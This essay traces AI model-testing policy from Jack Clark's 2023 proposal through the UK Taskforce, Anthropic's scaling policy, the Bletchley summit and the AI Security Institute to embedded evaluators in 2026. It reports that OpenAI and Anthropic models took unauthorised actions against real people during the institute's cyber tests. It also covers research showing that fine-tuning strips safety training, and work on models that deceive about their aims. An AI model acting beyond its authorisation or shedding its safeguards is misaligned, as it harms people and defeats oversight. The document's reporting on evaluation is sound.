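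Clark was still confused at the end of the year, and wrote about it again in issue 351. He said that, with enough resources flowing into AI, pretty much everything the technology makes possible will happen. He thought individuals could speed up some capabilities, describe clearly what was coming, or decline to take part. Testing is a way of describing what is coming, so on this view it gives society some warning but does not determine where the technology goes.

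### September: Anthropic's scaling policy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, named after the biosafety levels laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. Level 1 covered systems that posed no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. Anthropic put its own Claude models at level 2, which meant they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but gave little useful help beyond what a search engine could provide.

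A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with search engines or textbooks, or if it showed a low-level ability to act on its own. Anthropic would then need much stronger security against theft of the weights, and could not deploy the model if expert testers, trying hard to misuse it, showed a meaningful risk of catastrophe. The company promised to define level 4 before it reached level 3. During training, it would test for the next level each time effective computation grew fourfold, and would pause if a model reached that level before the safeguards were ready.

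Anthropic's policy addressed two gaps in Clark's July proposal. It tied test results to consequences, a link Campos had found missing, and it moved some testing into the training period, as Conjecture wanted. But Anthropic wrote the thresholds, ran the tests and judged the results, and its board could approve changes to the policy. In February 2026 the company adopted a third version, which dropped the firm promise to pause on its own whenever safeguards fell behind and relied more on published safety goals and risk reports.

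### The Taskforce hires

On 7 September the British government gave its Foundation Model Taskforce a narrower name, the Frontier AI Taskforce. In its first progress report, published that day, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said it existed because a neutral third party had to develop technical evaluations. Otherwise, it wrote, "we risk AI companies marking their own homework". Growth was still one of the government's aims, and a ministerial statement on 19 September, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2023), described the £100 million as money to help Britain adopt safe AI.

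When Hogarth, the chair, arrived in June, he found one frontier AI researcher in the department, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join in April and had three years' experience. Hogarth measured progress by the research team's combined experience. After 11 weeks, the total was 50 years. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) put it at 150 years in its second progress report, on 30 October.

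The measure is a poor guide to what the team could do. It counts one professor with fifteen years of experience as equal to five people with Rajkumar's three, and it may not count an engineer who can keep a cluster running at all. Neither report gives the number of staff, so nobody can check directly whether the Taskforce had reached the 15 to 20 people Clark asked for. It had recruited Yarin Gal, a machine learning professor at Oxford, as research director, and Jade Leung, who had led work on governance at OpenAI. Engineers came first on Clark's list, and the Taskforce was still advertising for senior research and software engineers two days before the summit.

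Clark had also wanted a charismatic full-time leader and people with political skill. The Taskforce divided these jobs between Hogarth and its director, Ollie Ilott. Hogarth wrote both reports like a startup founder updating investors, and Ilott had run the Prime Minister's domestic private office. Clark had wondered whether Sunak would protect a small new body from the rest of government, and Sunak had now given it one of his own senior officials.

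The Taskforce made less visible progress on access, Clark's top priority. In September it reported that companies had "already committed" to giving deep access to their models. In late October, four months after the original promise, it was still "working in collaboration" with them to secure that access. Some access may have been in place by then, but the Taskforce did not name a model it could test or describe the terms.

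The Taskforce did much better on Clark's next item, tests for misuse and alignment, mainly by finding partners. ARC Evals, a non-profit that checks whether models could copy themselves and adapt without human help, would work on risks just beyond the frontier of current AI. The security firm Trail of Bits took on computer security, and the 11 partners included biosecurity specialists. Apollo Research joined in October to study models that deceive people about their aims, a problem close to the example Clark had tentatively offered in July.

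The advisory board fit his argument about secret knowledge. Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser, sat on it with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano. No university could have assembled that board, and few companies could have asked its members how useful a model's answer about a weapon was.

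The Taskforce gave social effects more weight than Clark had. He had ranked work on them at P2 because others already did it. The Taskforce brought in some of those others, including the two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project and Rumman Chowdhury, who had led the largest public exercise in attacking generative AI models at that summer's DEF CON hacking conference. Societal harm was one of four subjects it prepared to demonstrate at the summit, along with misuse, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. As for Clark's other lower priorities, neither report proposes regulations or announces a grant programme. The Taskforce spoke of its evaluations helping to set a global standard but did not describe a separate science of testing.

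The two plans differed on computing. Clark wanted a small team to rent machines from the public cloud and mostly send prompts through an API. The Taskforce worked with Downing Street's data scientists to get its first infrastructure, and it planned to fine-tune models and study their inner workings, which requires far more access than an API normally allows. It also helped launch Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol that had not yet been built.

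The Taskforce did much of what Clark had recommended, although this doesn't show that he caused it. Its sponsors had talked about safety research and early access before he published his essay, and several organisations were giving the Taskforce similar advice.

The word "neutral" is harder to accept than the rest. The Taskforce hired from DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, and Christiano had run a research team at OpenAI. ARC Evals had tested models for both OpenAI and Anthropic. The field was so small that a government that refused everyone with such ties would have had almost nobody to hire. A tester paid by the state is also still in a better position to report bad news than one paid by the developer. But the Taskforce depended on the companies for people and access, which left it open to capture.

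### October: broken safeguards and published policies

In issue 344, in the second half of October, Clark covered an experiment that made testing look harder. Researchers at Princeton and Virginia Tech took models trained to refuse harmful requests and fine-tuned them, which means training them a little further on new examples. With 100 harmful examples, the rate of harmful answers rose from 1.8% to 91.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 80% for Llama 2. Ten examples that only taught a model to be more obedient also undid most of its safety training, and ordinary, harmless data could weaken that training too.

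Clark concluded that releasing a model's weights makes its safeguards worthless. That is fair when someone is determined to misuse the model, but the researchers also altered GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose weights were secret, through a service that OpenAI sold. A company can monitor such a service or shut it down, whereas Meta no longer had that control over Llama 2. Still, a government that tested only the finished product through an API would have missed the danger in both cases.

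The leading AI developers were writing up their safety policies, which Britain had asked them to publish before the summit. On 27 October the government published its own paper, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, which readers could compare with the companies' policies. The paper has nine headings, including scaling up responsibly, evaluating models, protecting weights, reporting weaknesses, watching for misuse and controlling what goes into the training data. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, counts 42 separate practices in it. The government suggested these practices but did not require them.

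Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that answered. Researchers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge compared the published policies with the government's list and ranked Anthropic's first. This was partly to be expected, because the list opens with a framework for responsible scaling much like the one Anthropic had issued five weeks earlier. The comparison also covered only what companies had published, so it could not show how well they followed their policies or whether they did more than they described.

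Even so, the exercise made the companies somewhat more accountable. Some of the White House promises in July were so general that almost any conduct would have satisfied them. By the end of October, outsiders could compare six companies' answers and see what was missing. Officials made this possible by asking specific questions before they could test much themselves.

### Everything machines

Clark did not mention those policies in issue 346, published the week of the summit. He led with the British government's assessment of the security risks of generative AI up to 2025, to which the intelligence services had contributed. According to the assessment, the technology was "more likely to amplify existing risks than create wholly new ones" over the next 18 months, but would sharply increase the speed and scale of some threats. It would also let less skilled attackers do things they previously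 could not.

Clark picked out fairly sober details from the assessment. Criminals would use AI as readily as anyone else, and it would very probably make fraud, ransomware, impersonation and child sexual abuse images more common. Terrorists might use it for propaganda, recruitment and planning, but the need for physical supplies would almost certainly still hold back sophisticated physical attacks. The assessment treated open release as a form of proliferation, with consequences for global security. The AI Safety Institute, which later took over the Taskforce's work, recalled that the government made the unusual decision to include previously classified information in that month's discussion paper on AI risk. This was a small example of the advantage Clark had said governments had.

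Clark explained the findings by calling modern generative systems "everything machines". Their makers want them to model any kind of text and respond suitably to any input. Because such a machine can do everything, it will be able to do bad things without anyone designing it to. He thought that how society copes with these tools would determine its regulations.

The phrase is a good explanation of why a developer cannot simply leave the dangerous part out. Many of the skills a model needs to repair computer code are also useful for breaking it. But the assessment itself shows that the phrase goes too far, because a chatbot can describe a weapon without supplying the materials. The harm someone can do with a model's information depends on what else they need, which differs greatly between, for example, a fraudulent email and a biological attack. The argument also implies that no list of tests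 can cover every use of a machine built to respond to anything, an awkward problem for evaluation that Clark did not address. Testers have to choose which dangers to look for, and they learn little about the others from a clean result.

In the same issue, Clark summarised Sunak's 26 October speech and noticed that Sunak had replaced the usual optimism with "constructive pessimism". Sunak warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons and that, in the most unlikely but extreme cases, "humanity could lose control of AI completely". He promised to expand the government's ability to evaluate models, to turn the Taskforce's work into a permanent AI Safety Institute, and to seek a global expert panel to publish a report on the state of AI science. He said Britain would not rush to regulate because it first had to understand what it would be regulating.

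Clark had recommended the same order in July, with measurement first and rules afterwards. A prime minister can also use it to put off rules indefinitely, and Sunak set no date or test result that would end the wait. Clark did not press him on this. He commented on only one of the proposals, the government's plan to spend almost a billion pounds on a supercomputer and share it with researchers and businesses. He compared it to a proposed national research resource in the United States and called both sensible, though in July he had been scornful of government machines as a home for the Taskforce.

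His reasons became clearer in issue 347, where he discussed a paper by a group of prominent researchers. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* called for audits during training, powers to pause development, and scaling policies that outsiders could scrutinise. Clark found many of the recommendations sensible but thought they made most sense as the reaction of established powers to a new one, because a tiny number of companies knew something about the future that governments did not. He blamed governments for this, since they had chosen not to pay for basic research and the supercomputers it needs, and he thought AI policy would be simpler if many more organisations were building such models. In July he had told a small testing team to stay out of training, and he had offered the Security Council no way to spread development more widely, which public spending on research and computing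 would at least begin to do.

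## November 2023 and after: the summit and what became of Clark's proposals

On 1 November 2023, the first day of the Bletchley Park summit, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. They recognised that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either deliberately or by accident. They promised to study the risks together and to hold further summits, first in South Korea and then in France. The declaration set no rules, and each country remained free to write its own.

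An agreement on the second day came closer to what Clark had asked for. Sunak announced that "like-minded governments and AI companies" would work together on testing new models before release. Ten countries and the EU took part, but China did not. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI agreed to "deepen" the access they already gave the Taskforce. The agreement was not legally binding, and nobody published terms setting how long before a launch a government would receive a model. Clark had imagined that officials would have some say over a launch, but under the Bletchley agreement a company could launch a model regardless of what the testers found.

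Sunak also turned the Taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, still chaired by Hogarth, and the US government announced an institute of its own. Yoshua Bengio agreed to chair an international report on the science of AI safety. His team published an interim version in May 2024 and the full report in January 2025. The report summarised the evidence for governments without recommending particular policies, so it was a much larger version of the landscape report that Clark had ranked at P2.

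### Verdicts on the summit

Sunak said the summit's achievements would "tip the balance in favor of humanity", according to Quartz's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, one of the organisers explained the summit's timing to a Commons committee, saying that OpenAI had reportedly spent about $60 million on training GPT-4 and that the models due in 2024 would have 10 to 100 times that investment.

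Many critics objected to the guest list. More than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and individuals had already complained in an open letter that the summit left out the people AI would affect most. Riekeles and von Thun (2023) argued in *AI won't be safe until we rein in Big Tech* that the summit put input from large companies ahead of input from civil society. They wrote just after OpenAI's board had thrown the company into chaos by dismissing its chief executive, Sam Altman, and they took this as proof that Europe should impose strict duties on such firms. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch academic programme, went further and said the policy discussion looked increasingly like "safety washing". It called for firm legal limits and a safety agenda based on material harm.

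The companies had to be there for the testing agreement because they had the models, but that is a weaker reason for giving them so much of the discussion about which risks mattered. The critics shared Clark's worry about corporate power, but they wanted binding duties at once, while he wanted governments to learn to measure AI first.

The British government listed the summit's participants by organisation, including Anthropic, and no public record shows whether Clark attended. Dario Amodei spoke for the company about its Responsible Scaling Policy. He said that overall progress in AI was fairly predictable but that particular abilities were not, which was why Anthropic tested its models at intervals. He described such policies as a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it, and hoped governments would turn the best parts of them into testing and auditing regimes.

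### Who counts as an incumbent

In *Import AI 347*, published four days after the summit closed, Clark (2023) mentioned the summit only as background to *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, a paper by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023). They were mostly prominent academics from North America, China, Europe and Israel, and they wanted companies and governments to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They also proposed audits and powers to pause, and wanted governments to monitor large computing clusters and possibly license the development of powerful systems.

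Clark read these proposals as the reaction of established powers to a newcomer, which they want to watch and, if it becomes a threat, "nullify". This explains well why governments might adopt the paper's ideas, but it is less fair to the computer science professors who wrote it. They are hardly political incumbents, and they gave their own reason, that spending on safety had fallen far behind spending on capability. Explaining who would gain from a rule also doesn't show whether the rule is good. Clark's own company has had to answer the same kind of argument about its motives.

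In July Clark had presented the companies as powerful and governments as needing to catch up. In November he described governments as the established power and the companies as challengers. The two descriptions are compatible, because a state can have the police and the courts and still know much less about a new technology than the firm that makes it. But his proposal for the Taskforce was a way for the state to see what the newcomers were doing, which by his November account is the first half of what incumbents want, and he left the second half to others.

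He also blamed the small number of developers on governments that had not invested, and the organisers' figures partly support him. GPT-4 was rumoured to have cost $60 million to train, less than the £100 million Britain had just given the Taskforce, so a rich state could have paid for a similar training run. At 10 to 100 times that price, the next models would cost between $600 million and $6 billion, and few governments would have spent $6 billion on a single model. They would also have needed engineers whom the companies were paying very well. By late 2023 it was much harder for a government to start developing frontier models than it would have been two years earlier, although publicly funded computing could still help academics study the companies' models.

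In the weeks after the summit, Clark also covered technical work that could increase the number of developers without public spending. Issue 349 discussed a DeepMind method for training one model on groups of machines that communicate only occasionally. In issue 352, Clark described LinguaLinked, software from the University of California, Irvine, that splits a language model across several mobile phones. The researchers ran models of up to 3 billion parameters, tiny by frontier standards, on four phones. Clark thought such methods could make AI "functionally ungovernable", because most policy assumes that officials can find AI in large data centres.

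He also noticed that a good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon would let a hostile developer measure how close its own model is to doing so. The independent researcher Paul Bricman proposed publishing the questions with only a hash of each answer, a scrambled version that is hard to reverse but that anyone can check a guess against. Developers could then test a model without the testers publishing dangerous answers. The questions might still reveal sensitive information, and the method works best when answers are short and exact.

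In June 2024, five years after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Clark used *Import AI* 375 to reconsider his field. He had become increasingly uneasy with licences for AI development, a worldwide halt and rules that would make it harder to release large open models. He thought people should treat the power structures behind such ideas as dangerous in themselves, and should advocate a few measures that would be useful in many possible futures. In November 2023 he had called many of the recommendations in the Bengio paper sensible, without saying which. In 2025, in *Import AI* 410, he wrote about people who enter AI policy because they literally believe that badly managed AI could end the world, and called policy of this kind "very difficult". Both essays are closer to the advice he gave in July 2023 than to the more demanding plans that other people published that summer, though neither is a judgement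 of the Bletchley summit.

### Access to the models

Access was the only item Clark ranked P0, but in April 2024, less than six months after the summit, Politico reported that most of the leading companies had not let the institute test their models before release. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, Google DeepMind had given such access, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful model available to the public, without a period for British testing. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, objected that companies could not satisfy separate testers in every country.

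Clark told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement", and said Anthropic was working with the institute on how to do it. The remark was awkward because his plan depended on access, but it is probably true. A company has to finish a version of the model early enough for outsiders to study it, while its competitors are hurrying, and both the company and the testers have secrets to protect. In his July essay, Clark had described what the government's engineers would need but had said little about what companies would have to do. Two months after his remark, Anthropic gave the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet to test before release.

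Access improved after that but remained voluntary. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, reported that civil society groups worried Google DeepMind was breaking its commitments in how it released new models. Meanwhile, OpenAI and Anthropic were building closer relationships with the testing bodies.

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic said it had cut off access to its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the US government ordered it to block foreign nationals on national security grounds (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*). According to a University of Surrey paper, the company disabled the models for everyone because it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July. The Surrey paper advised Britain to list the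 loss of access to frontier AI as a national risk and to negotiate guarantees of access with other governments, because a commercial contract had offered no protection.

Then on 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the British institute first. Mythos and Fable are the same underlying model, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains, but Mythos has looser safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is available only to approved organisations. Testers therefore need Mythos to find out the most the model can do in those fields.

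The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* repeated the claim that this was the first time anyone had kept a major model from the institute before launch. Claude 3 had also been kept from it in 2024, so this was more accurately the first such break after regular access had begun. American organisations did get the model. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, responded that an institute that depends on voluntary participation "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing mandatory.

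The reason became clearer later that month, when *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain until American officials had tested them. An official said the aim was to secure US systems first and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Washington reversed the request in October, after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reported that Narayan was very confident that testing would continue. When reporters asked him whether the deal would last, he said that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be realistic about how permanent any outcome would be. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that Anthropic's November technical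 report on Mythos 5.2 has a section on testing by the British institute.

Clark had told the Taskforce to expect pressure from companies, but he did not plan for another government blocking the testers' access to a model. Mandatory testing would only partly solve this problem. Parliament could forbid the sale of an untested model in Britain, but it could not make an American company hand over a model that the US government had told it not to share abroad.

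### What the institute became

In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, called this a logical next step that would help "unleash AI and grow the economy". Fortune (2025) compared his remarks with the US vice-president's speech in Paris that week. The institute would focus on serious security risks, such as cyberattacks and weapons, and would not work on bias. Clark had kept tests for bias, though he ranked them below tests for misuse.

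The institute outgrew Clark's proposal in most other ways. He had asked for 15 to 20 people, and it came to employ more than 100 technical staff. Bloomberg has described it as the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models. In May 2024 it published Inspect, free software for running evaluations. This addressed his complaint that the existing tools were poor and badly documented. The institute also gives grants, which he had put last in his proposal.

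The AI Security Institute published its first overview of two years of testing, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025, having already published results for individual models. Some of the institute's most useful findings concern how fast the risks change. In November 2025 it estimated that models' abilities in cyberattack tasks were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even this faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. In an evaluation published in April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

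The institute has also found that recent open-weight models match the cyber abilities of frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Officials can use this gap to estimate roughly how long they have to prepare after a closed model shows a dangerous ability. Clark hoped a government would establish this sort of fact for itself, and it would be less convincing coming from a company that sells closed models.

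In August 2026 the institute said that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cyber tests, and that it had changed its procedures, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). Clark had asked for two people to set up and maintain the computing cluster, but a team that tests agents like these also needs people who can keep them from reaching the internet.

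### Evaluators inside the companies

By late 2026, the most ambitious attempt to check AI companies' claims about their models came from private evaluators working inside the companies. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR access much like an employee's. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had worked with the Taskforce in 2023 under its old name, ARC Evals. Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners that regulators station in banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, and it gives other outside evaluators less access and less freedom to publish.

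OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each covering a defined area of work. The four groups can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These limits are reasonable up to a point, because a report could reveal how to steal or misuse a model. But readers cannot easily tell whether a company removed a sentence for security or to avoid embarrassment. Anthropic and OpenAI also chose to let their examiners in, and no law requires them to keep doing so, whereas a bank cannot refuse its examiners.

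This kind of access lets evaluators answer questions that they cannot answer through an API. METR (2026) evaluated Mythos 5.2 in September under a more limited arrangement, using API access, a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. METR was not paid, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR found that the model was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. For a broader view, METR referred readers to its later assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, for which it had much more internal information.

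Clark had anticipated that subject in issue 347, where he described how the chip company NVIDIA had trained language models on its own design data to help its engineers. He wrote that AI companies might be starting to build systems that speed up their own work, and he expected progress at the frontier to compound if that happened. Three years later, METR estimated that AI was making AI research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to 3 times, a speedup that nobody could have measured by prompting a model.

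Outsiders could also use the estimate to dispute Anthropic's judgements. Within days Mowshowitz cited it to argue that Anthropic was wrong to conclude that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed one of the company's own risk thresholds for autonomy. He agreed with its decision on biological threats and tentatively accepted its rating of misalignment risk as low. Anthropic still made the decision on autonomy, under a policy it had written and could change.
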